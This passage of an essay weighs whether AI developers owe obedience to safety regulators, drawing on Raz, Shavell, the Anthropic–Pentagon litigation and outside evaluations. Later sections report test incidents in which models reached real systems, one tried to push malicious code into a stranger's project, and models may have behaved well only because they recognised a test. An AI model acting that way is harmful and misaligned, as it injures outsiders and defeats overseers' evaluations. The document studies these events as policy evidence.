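Simmons's objections have less force when applied to a company. Most citizens are born under their government, but a developer's founders chose to apply for a corporate charter and could choose where to do so. They wanted limited liability, which means the owners don't have to pay the company's debts themselves. The company has therefore accepted benefits in a way that many citizens have not. It is less clear what it owes in return, since a charter from the state of Delaware is hardly a promise to obey the US Commerce Department.

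Simmons also denies only that there is a general duty to obey all of a state's laws. Raz denied this duty too, but still thought that a particular body could bind particular people on particular subjects. A developer might have no duty to obey the law as such and still have a duty to wait when a competent regulator tells it to, because of what it owes to the people its model could harm. Simmons would ask where the developer had consented. They disagree about whether duties to third parties can justify authority without consent. The view that they can seems more plausible for a company testing dangerous models than for a citizen deciding how to live.

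### What a developer knows about its own model

Engineers may care less about Wolff than about the fact that they, not the regulator, built the model. Anthropic made this argument carefully in January 2026, while negotiating with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude. The company wanted to keep its contract's prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people without human intervention. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes an email in which Amodei wrote that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

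The two limits relied on different kinds of knowledge. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. The company was probably best placed to know how often Claude makes mistakes. But "reliably" also involves a judgement about how many mistaken killings a military may risk, which is not an engineering question. The company's objection to surveillance was even less technical. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but it is mainly a claim about law and privacy.

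A developer may also know little about how its customers use a model. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that Anthropic had no direct view of what the Pentagon did with Claude and no technical means of enforcing the two limits. Anthropic's knowledge of the model gave it good reason to warn the Pentagon and expect a serious answer. A developer in a similar position should expect a safety regulator to listen to what it says about the model's behaviour, but this doesn't entitle the developer to decide how much danger strangers should bear.

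### Dean Ball's alternative to a central regulator

Even if developers shouldn't have the last word, it may be a mistake to give it to a single government agency. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan, makes this case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He draws on public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives. Firms often shape the rules of the agency that oversees them, even without corruption, because officials depend on the firms for technical information.

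Ball is at least as worried about pressure from other industries. AI threatens the business of lawyers, universities, hospitals, banks and media companies, and an agency with power over every frontier model would give them all one place to lobby. Lawyers, for example, might seek a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to review a model's legal answers. Ball thinks weighing such interests against the public's is a political task for legislatures, and that a supposedly technical agency would let politicians avoid it.

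He also doubts that an agency would have the means to do its job. Governments are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often fails to fund the duties it creates. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was enforcing controls on advanced chips with old computer systems and too little money. (The Commerce Department applied this bureau's export rules to Anthropic in June.) In Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball adds that every AI law contains assumptions about what AI is, and that AI itself will overturn them. He would rather wait for harms to appear and then pass narrow laws against them.

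Waiting is a poor policy if the first harm is an epidemic. Ball partly accepts this, since he writes that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of abilities that have only just appeared. He proposes that the government license several competing private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. The body would check whether its members met a heightened standard of care. Those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing their models, while developers that didn't join would remain exposed to those lawsuits.

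Although Ball opposes a central regulator, his scheme gives little support to a developer that wants to rely on its own judgement. A developer that joined would be accepting someone else's standard, much as if it had made a promise. It could still choose whether to join and which body to join, but that choice is also the scheme's main weakness, because the bodies would compete for the firms they check and so have an incentive to be lenient. Ball recognises this and proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

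His worry about lobbying is strongest for an agency that can regulate anything a model does. Lawyers would gain much less from influencing an agency that could act only on weapons and major cyberattacks. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep a safety regulator's remit narrow, but a weaker reason to ignore an order within that remit.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials might also use power over AI companies for political ends. The negotiations over Claude turned into the most serious example so far.

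In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally applied the label a few days later. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security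 and the other as essential.

The Pentagon was acting as a customer and a security body, not as a safety regulator. It asked for fewer restrictions on a product it was buying, so Anthropic was rejecting a contract term rather than disobeying a directive to reduce a risk to the public. The Pentagon could have switched to another supplier. Lin agreed it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help.

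Hegseth applied the label under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she set aside the label under one statute and blocked the government from enforcing the wider bans.

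On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important military operations to fail. At the hearing in May he had seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case and stressed that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

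The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain under one law, while Lin's ruling blocks the broader bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary injunction was still pending in October.

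Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Even on the appeals court's view, Anthropic lost military business because it would not loosen its safety limits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company now argues the ruling exposes other American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic had routinely deferred to any government department on any subject, it would have dropped both limits. This is a strong argument against general deference, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should wait sixty days when a safety regulator tells it to, because nobody at the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to be more careful.

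Ball takes the dispute as a reason to keep AI in private hands under light regulation. Speaking to Mounk, he asked listeners to imagine a government that owned every bank and could watch and control what everyone spent. The example supports private ownership, but privately owned banks also take orders from supervisors about how much risk they may run, and few people think this makes their customers unfree. Mounk also worries about private control, because companies could end up with technology that can break into nuclear weapons programmes. If no regulator could stop a developer, its chief executive would have much of the power that Ball fears giving the government, and voters could not remove that executive.

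The danger of abuse is a good reason to limit what a safety regulator can order and to keep it separate from the departments that buy models, but not to do without a regulator that can order a developer to stop.

### When an order does not bind

Even a developer that accepts a regulator's authority has no duty to obey an order outside the regulator's jurisdiction. American law forbids agencies to issue orders "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". Lin found that nine departments and agencies had broken this rule when they cut off Anthropic, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

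Jurisdiction is often less clear. Lawyers disagreed about whether the export rules covered the letter of 12 June, and a company can usually find a lawyer who doubts that an unwelcome order is lawful. If the regulator has a reasonable argument that it has the authority to give the order, and the order only requires the company to withhold something, the company should obey and let a court decide. It can ignore an order that no competent lawyer would defend.

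An order given in bad faith also fails to bind. If an official invents a safety concern to punish a company, the order doesn't reflect reasons the company already has, as the service view requires, or carry out the legislature's decision, as the democratic view requires. Companies will be tempted to see bad faith everywhere, so they should look for evidence that an outsider could check.

Lin had evidence of this kind. The Pentagon prepared its factual case for the label one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 17 March a senior official, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim and wrote instead about the risk of model updates. He had also emailed Anthropic the day after the label became final to say they were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court still rejected the claim of retaliation, so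 even a company with such evidence can't be sure that judges will agree about an official's motives.

An official's bad motive doesn't make a model safe either. If an official with a grudge orders a model offline, and the company's own tests show that the model can help someone make a nerve agent, the company must keep it offline because of that danger, not because of the order.

Mistaken orders are harder to deal with, because an authority would be useless if its orders bound people only when they were correct. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, all but one of them whole numbers, and gets a whole number. Anyone can see that the total is wrong, although it may be out by only a fraction. Another total might be out by thousands and look sensible until someone does the sum again.

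An exception for clear mistakes would leave authority useful, because people could spot those mistakes without redoing the authority's work. They would have to redo that work to find great mistakes, so an exception for those would make authority useless. Raz says his theory could allow clear mistakes to cancel an order, but he doesn't say whether they do.

An order is clearly mistaken if it tells a company to take down a model it withdrew last year, or if it relies on a test of a rival's product. If the regulator's test overstates a model's skill with viruses by a factor of five, the mistake is much greater, but the company can discover it only by repeating the evaluation and arguing about the method. The engineers who object to the sixty-day delay are in this position, however sure they feel, so their objection doesn't free the company from the order. Even when a mistake is clear, the company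 should normally call the regulator before doing anything else, because the regulator may have typed the wrong name and be worried about a model that is still on sale.

Engineers who are right most of the time can still do more harm by ignoring orders than by obeying them. Suppose a company receives ten orders to delay a model over several years, and each delay costs the company and its users $200 million. The engineers think all ten are needless, and they are right about nine. The tenth prevents an attack that would have caused $5 billion of damage. Obeying all ten orders costs $2 billion, while ignoring all ten costs $5 billion. It would be best to obey only the tenth, but the engineers can't tell which one that is.

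Obeying a mistaken order can be dangerous, but these figures include only the wasted time and money. For example, a regulator might order a company to install a new safeguard by midnight, when the company's engineers have just found that it disables an older one. The company should tell the regulator at once, since the regulator probably doesn't know. If officials insist, the company has no duty to make the model more dangerous, but it should look for a safe way to achieve what they want, such as taking the model offline until the new safeguard works.

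### Protesting, going to court and refusing

A company that disagrees with an order can nearly always comply and protest, as Anthropic did in June, before it considers refusing. The public is no less safe, and the regulator learns why the company thinks the order is a mistake. The company should be honest about the evidence and shouldn't publish anything that would help attackers, such as the wording of a jailbreak. Protest can still be risky. The government told Lin's court that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Companies would soon stop telling a safety regulator about its mistakes if it punished them for criticism.

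A company can ask for reasons whenever a regulator gives an order without them. If the order is to hold something back, the company should comply while it waits for an answer. In an emergency, the regulator may have to act first and explain later. But Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that would justify labelling Anthropic before hearing from it. She also relied on a Supreme Court ruling that agencies must give their real reasons for important decisions, so that judges and the public can examine them. A company that asks early and in writing can more easily show later that the regulator had no good answer.

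A company can also ask a court for a stay, which suspends an order until the court decides the case. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's label, although Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

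A developer that seeks a stay of a safety directive is asking the public to bear the risk while the case continues, so lost revenue should seldom justify one. A stay is easier to justify if obeying would do serious harm that winning the case could not undo, for example if the order requires the company to publish a model's weights. If the order would only cause an ordinary delay, the company should keep complying until the court rules.

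Lawsuits are usually too slow to help with the order that prompted them. Anthropic filed both of its cases against the Pentagon on 9 March. Lin's final judgment came 171 days later, and the Washington court took 200 days even on an expedited schedule. A sixty-day delay would have ended long before either ruling. A company should sue mainly when an agency claims a power it is likely to use again, or when there is good evidence of bad faith. Since no court ruled on the letter of 12 June, the next developer to receive one like it will have the same doubts about whether it is lawful.

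A company is justified in refusing an order that is plainly outside the regulator's powers. It is also justified in refusing when obeying would seriously endanger people, the regulator has heard the company's warning and insisted, and no court can act in time. Orders to hold a model back will rarely fit either case. A company that refuses should immediately tell the regulator what it is doing and why, so that officials who still disagree can try to stop it.

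### Doing more than the regulator requires

A developer can be more careful than a directive requires without protesting or suing. If the regulator orders it to wait sixty days before launching a model, it can wait ninety. The order overrides the developer's view on whether a shorter delay would be safe, but the regulator normally has no reason to stop it from waiting longer. A safety directive therefore usually sets a minimum, and the developer's judgement still matters a great deal in deciding whether to do more. If the developer finds a danger in testing that the regulator missed, it should keep the model offline after day sixty, even if the regulator has approved the launch.

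Doing more than a directive requires can defeat its purpose, so some directives aren't minimum standards. If a regulator tells every developer to report incidents on the same form, a company that uses its own, more thorough form makes the reports harder to compare. If a regulator orders a company to keep a defensive model running during an attack on the power grid, withdrawing the model out of caution could leave the grid exposed.

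Katsas's concern about models shutting down during military operations is similar, because a restriction that seems cautious to a developer may endanger people who depend on the model. Developers can reduce this danger by agreeing on their limits before anyone relies on the model. Anthropic had put its two limits in the contract, and Lin found that the company could not shut Claude down once the Pentagon was using it.

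## Who judges safety better: knowledge against incentives

The engineers who built a model usually know more about it than any official does, but their employer makes money by releasing it. Both facts affect whether a regulator passes the service view's test. A simple calculation can illustrate how much each matters, though its numbers are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real ones.

### An illustration with 100 models

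Suppose developers build 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe. Releasing a safe model brings society a gain of 10, releasing an unsafe one brings a loss of 100, and withholding a model brings 0. The developers' test flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The regulator's less accurate test flags 75% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones.

If a developer releases only the models that pass its own test, 72 of the 80 safe models and 2 of the 20 unsafe ones reach the public. The gain is 720 and the harm is 200, for an average net gain of 5.2 across all 100 models. If the regulator instead allows only the models that pass its test, 64 safe models and 5 unsafe ones reach the public. The gain is 640 and the harm is 500, for an average net gain of 1.4.

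Now suppose the developer keeps the whole gain from a release but bears only 3% of the harm, because most of the harm falls on strangers who are never compensated. Its test has flagged 26 models, of which 18 are unsafe and 8 are safe. By releasing all 26, the company would gain 80 and lose 54, which is 3% of the 1,800 in total harm, so it releases them along with the rest. Across all the releases, society gains 800 from the safe models and loses 2,000 from the unsafe ones, an average of −12 per model.

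| Who decides | Safe models released (of 80) | Unsafe models released (of 20) | Average result per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased developer, using its own test | 72 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Regulator, using its weaker test | 64 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Developer that bears 3% of the harm | 80 | 20 | −12 |

So the regulator, although it knows less than either developer, does much better than the biased one and worse than the unbiased one. The biased developer has exactly the same test as the unbiased one, but its knowledge does the public no good because it has no reason to act on it.

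A developer can behave well even if it remains somewhat biased. In this example, it would hold back the flagged models if it bore more than about 4.4% of the harm, because its share would then exceed the 80 it could earn from them. If half of the gain from a release went to users, bearing 3% would be enough. Real companies seldom make this calculation openly, and a biased company is more likely to find reasons to doubt a flag than to release a model it believes is dangerous. It may also test less thoroughly.

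An unbiased developer can use both its own test and the regulator's by obeying every order to hold a model back and also holding back the models its own test flags. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the regulator will stop about 14 of the 72 safe models that the developer would have released, and 1.5 of the 2 unsafe ones. The lost gain almost equals the prevented harm, so the average rises only from 5.2 to 5.26. In the worst case, the regulator catches neither unsafe model, all 16 of its false alarms fall on models the developer had passed, and the average falls to 3.6.

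A developer can't easily know whether it is biased. If it is unbiased, obeying the regulator's holds lowers the result by at most 1.6 per model. If it is biased, obeying them improves the result by 13.4, from −12 to 1.4. With these numbers, a developer should obey if it thinks the chance that it is biased is more than about 11%, and only a very confident company would put the chance lower than that.

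### When the regulator does worse

The answer depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. If only 1 model in 50 were unsafe, the reckless developer's policy of releasing everything would yield 7.8 per model and the regulator's test would yield 7.3, because the test would hold back too many safe models for each disaster it prevented. The two yield the same when about 1 model in 38 is unsafe. But if an unsafe model did 1,000 of harm instead of 100, the regulator would do better whenever more than about 1 model in 376 was unsafe. The case for obeying a mediocre regulator is therefore strongest when the dangers are rare and enormous, and the regulator may do more harm than good when it deals with ordinary faults.

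The regulator's accuracy matters too. In the original example, if the regulator kept its 20% false-alarm rate, it would have to catch 94% of unsafe models to do as well as the unbiased developer. If it caught only 68%, it would do no better than banning all releases.

Officials also have biases. The public will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when she delays a safe one. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that American drug regulation had this effect. He estimated that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them, though economists still dispute how much of the fall the law caused. In the illustration, a regulator so timid that it held back every model would produce 0, which is well below 5.2 but much better than −12.

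Capture and politics can push officials in the other direction. If the regulator ignored half of its own flags because the companies had friends in the government, the average would fall to −5.3, worse than a total ban. A regulator that was strict with the government's critics and lenient with its friends could have a respectable average while making bad decisions about both groups.

Withholding a safe model can do damage beyond the lost gain, for example if hospitals needed it to defend themselves against hackers. The regulator in the illustration wrongly withholds 16 safe models. Each of those mistakes would have to do about 84 units of extra damage, nearly as much as an unsafe release, before the regulator did as badly as the biased developer. A hold that ends after sixty days does much less harm than a permanent one. If further tests always cleared the safe models, and the delay lost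 only a tenth of their value, the regulator's average would double to 2.8.

### Handing over the test results

The regulator in the illustration does worse than the unbiased developer only because it has a worse test. If the law made the developer hand over its results, the regulator could hold back every model that the developer's test had flagged. The average would then be 5.2 even if the developer was biased, or 5.26 if the regulator also used its own test. The developer's superior knowledge would be a reason to share it with the regulator rather than to ignore the regulator's orders.

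A developer that objects to an order because officials don't understand its model has a much weaker complaint if it has refused to show them its tests. Raz's test compares the developer with the regulator as it actually is, so a regulator from which the company has withheld information may have little authority. But the company would have caused the regulator's ignorance itself, and if its duty to the public includes sharing evidence of danger, it has already failed in that duty.

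Shared results help only if they are honest and complete. Suppose the company hid half of its flags, and the regulator trusted what it received and abandoned its own test. The average would fall to −3.4, and the regulator would have done better to ignore the company. A regulator therefore needs the raw records and staff who can check them. It also needs the power to require tests, because a company that expects every flag to delay it by sixty days has a reason to test less thoroughly.

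Companies can leave things out by accident too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had got into real computer systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the fourth case, and it told everyone affected. But it found the case because it had agreed to show an outsider its records, a benefit of disclosure that the illustration leaves out.

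Disclosure also carries risks. Test results can reveal how to get past a safeguard or how a company trains its models, so a leak from the regulator could help attackers and competitors. This risk is a good reason for officials to read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, but it doesn't justify withholding the material from them.

### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and rules

Lawsuits can also counter a developer's bias by making it bear more of the harm, while leaving the decision to the people who know most. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identifies four considerations for deciding when liability is better than regulation: how much the regulator and the firm each know about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether its victims would sue, and what each system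 costs to run.

The formal version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the first three interact. A firm spends x on precautions, and spending more lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. An accident would do harm h, which differs from firm to firm. The best level of spending for society minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises x + p(x)q·min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues it and y is everything it owns. If q is below 1, or the harm is greater than the firm's assets, the firm will spend too little. The 3% in the illustration could arise if, for example, the developer had a 10% chance of being sued and could pay for 30% of the harm.

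Shavell's regulator has the opposite problem. It doesn't know h for any particular firm, so it sets a single standard that would suit a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on safety, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

In his numerical example, the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on precautions. Lawsuits do better than this standard if firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and still do better at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard does better. Firms' knowledge of their own risks can therefore make up for a fair amount of bias in their incentives, but not an unlimited amount.

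Lawsuits deal poorly with the dangers that most concern AI regulators. No developer could pay for an epidemic that killed a million people, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model, if any, the attackers used. The largest developers could probably pay for most smaller harms, and someone who loses money through a chatbot's bad advice usually knows which company to sue. Shavell's conditions therefore support binding directives about catastrophes, but for ordinary harms they allow more reliance on developers' own judgement, backed by the threat of lawsuits. They also count against the protection from lawsuits in Ball's scheme, since a protected developer would have little financial reason to do more than its private regulator required.

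Shavell thinks it is usually best to use both regulation and lawsuits. If firms also face lawsuits, the regulator can set a lower standard, because firms that know they are especially dangerous will go beyond it. In his example, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70 in the first case and $76 in the second. In the third case it stays at $86.12, because the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make any firm do more.

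Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the firms don't, such as how toxic a substance is. The AI equivalent might be intelligence that a terrorist group is trying to use models to make a virus. If the danger is much greater than firms expect, a standard works better than lawsuits, because firms that underestimate the harm will take too little care even if they expect to pay for all of it. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't share what it knows. An AI regulator might not need to give an order if it could brief a few engineers with security clearance and the company was not biased.

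Shavell's main objection to regulation is that one standard has to fit every firm. That objection applies to a general rule about how long to test models, but much less to an order a regulator gives one company after examining its model. He also asks which system a society should choose, not whether a firm has a duty to obey, and the firms in his analysis take precautions only because it is in their financial interest.

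### Whether a developer can tell that it is the exception

A developer might accept all this and still think that it is an unbiased exception, or that this order is one of the regulator's mistakes. The accuracy argument for obedience works only if developers in this position are bad at recognising those mistakes. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people who could follow a formula or an adviser but preferred their own judgement.

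*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and four colleagues, combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health or behaviour with those of a fixed statistical formula. The experts were mostly clinicians. On average the formula was about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. More experienced experts did no better against the formula, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the patient.

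These studies compare experts with a rule, so they don't directly show what happens when an expert sees the rule's answer and overrides it. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which overriding is obviously right. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. However, people see such exceptions too often. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that had started using a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, and they had met the applicants, so they had information that the test didn't capture. But those who overruled it more often hired worse employees, who left sooner.

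The hiring managers are perhaps the closest parallel to a developer that overrides a regulator. They had private information, but their own preferences seem to have outweighed it.

In Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. They gave their own first answer more weight than the adviser's. People in such experiments typically move only 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice, though they would usually be more accurate if they moved halfway towards an equally good adviser. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, a regulator that gives an order without reasons should expect engineers to underrate it, even if they are sincere. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good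 reputation more easily than they gain one, so one embarrassing mistake could reduce trust in a regulator more than it should.

In one important respect, these findings don't carry over well to a dispute about an AI model. A statistical rule is consistent, and researchers have checked it against hundreds of known outcomes. A regulator's judgement about a possible catastrophe is another expert opinion with no such record, and the clinicians' failures give no reason to trust it. An engineer who has spent months testing a model also knows far more about it than a student knows about the date of a battle. But a company with a product to launch has a commercial reason to favour its own judgement, which the students and clinicians did not have. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a company should distrust its feeling that it is an exception than that the regulator is right.

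A company could replace that feeling with a record of its predictions. Each time it disagreed with an order, it could write down what it expected further tests to show and have someone with no stake in the launch score the prediction. Disasters are too rare to score, so the predictions would have to cover smaller questions, such as whether outsiders can turn a narrow jailbreak into a wide one within sixty days. Anthropic made a suitable claim in June, when it said that much weaker models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, because anyone who had the report could check it. A company that had been right in most of twenty such disagreements would have some evidence that it was an exception on that kind of question. Few developers can have received enough orders to build such a record, so for now little evidence supports a company's confidence that it is an exception.

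### What government testers can do

Governments have built some technical skill, mostly by agreement with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. By December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 models and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it examined. Some safeguards had become much harder to break. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later.

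CAISI in the United States started with much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 its testers nevertheless found two weaknesses that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The testers could combine these with another technique to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

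These cases weaken the assumption that the developer always has the better test. In the illustration, an outside test is valuable even if it is less accurate overall, as long as it catches different mistakes. Professional attackers who work for a government are likely to look in different places from a company's own engineers.

The European Union's AI Office can draw on the Commission's legal powers, while the British and American testers have relied mainly on cooperation. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled research funding and industrial policy. The same year, it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangerous abilities, which suggests it still lacked some of the expertise it needed. It has published much less of its own testing than the British institute.

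*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine arrangements for checking risky products, including aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. It finds that public bodies tend to do more of the work themselves when the danger to outsiders is great, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive and the information is sensitive. Frontier models meet all four conditions. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and gives a rough first estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. It didn't measure how well the nine arrangements worked, so the comparison shows how governments usually handle such risks but not whether they succeed.

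Government testers make mistakes too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a series of hacking exercises on simulated networks, with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute had set up some of the exercises wrongly, so that the instructions ruled out the intended solution. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access in such tests. The episode doesn't show that companies run safer tests than governments, because Anthropic's four incidents happened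 in much the same way, after an outside partner accidentally connected a test to the internet.

The institute and Anthropic then disagreed about why newer models behaved much better in the same situations. Anthropic suggested that better training might be part of the reason. The institute said it couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a test and behaved cautiously because of it, in which case they might behave worse in real use. Anthropic's explanation makes its products look safer, but it may still be correct. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have to choose between these two readings of the same evidence, and here the government's testers knew about as much as the developer did.

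### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has made the most detailed outside check on a developer's judgement so far. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The argument depends on several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's monitoring would probably catch dangerous behaviour.

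Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

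In the illustration, METR thought Anthropic's answer was probably right this time but had doubts about the company's test. A developer in that position can't claim much authority for its judgement about the next model, because the reason its answer was right will no longer hold as models become more capable.

The review also shows how much access matters. METR read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would have trusted the company too much. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no cuts and that none of their conclusions changed.

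METR found another gap between the two versions, in how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded this factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

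A company's incentives are most likely to affect its judgement when a result is this close to a threshold. That doesn't prove they did so here. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and METR's measure of progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on its assumptions. Still, the public version sounded more certain than the private one, in a way that favoured the company.

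There is also evidence that Anthropic cares about more than its profits. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists decisions that cost the company money, such as supporting California's safety law when regulation was unpopular and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. He was answering Nathan Calvin, who had pointed out that the company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Both points are relevant to the 4.4% in the illustration. A company with some conscience, or with a reputation to protect, may behave well even though it bears little of the harm financially. But outsiders can't measure a company's conscience, and it may change under new managers or new owners, which Anthropic will have if it completes the public share sale it filed for in October.

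Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, doesn't think good intentions are enough. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that every frontier company, not only Anthropic, underinvests in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He has seen such decisions from the inside, but he has also taken a side in the argument.

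METR depends heavily on the companies it examines. On 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department's letter, METR (2026) reported that it had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. For the next version, it had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the text of METR's summary of that version. A government department that had heard about a jailbreak the night before is unlikely to have understood the model better than specialists who had the company's cooperation.

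Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks better access would still not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside scientists need to see the evidence itself. She points out that these scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than a company's employees from going faster, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, and by the same reasoning it would let a developer judge its regulator.

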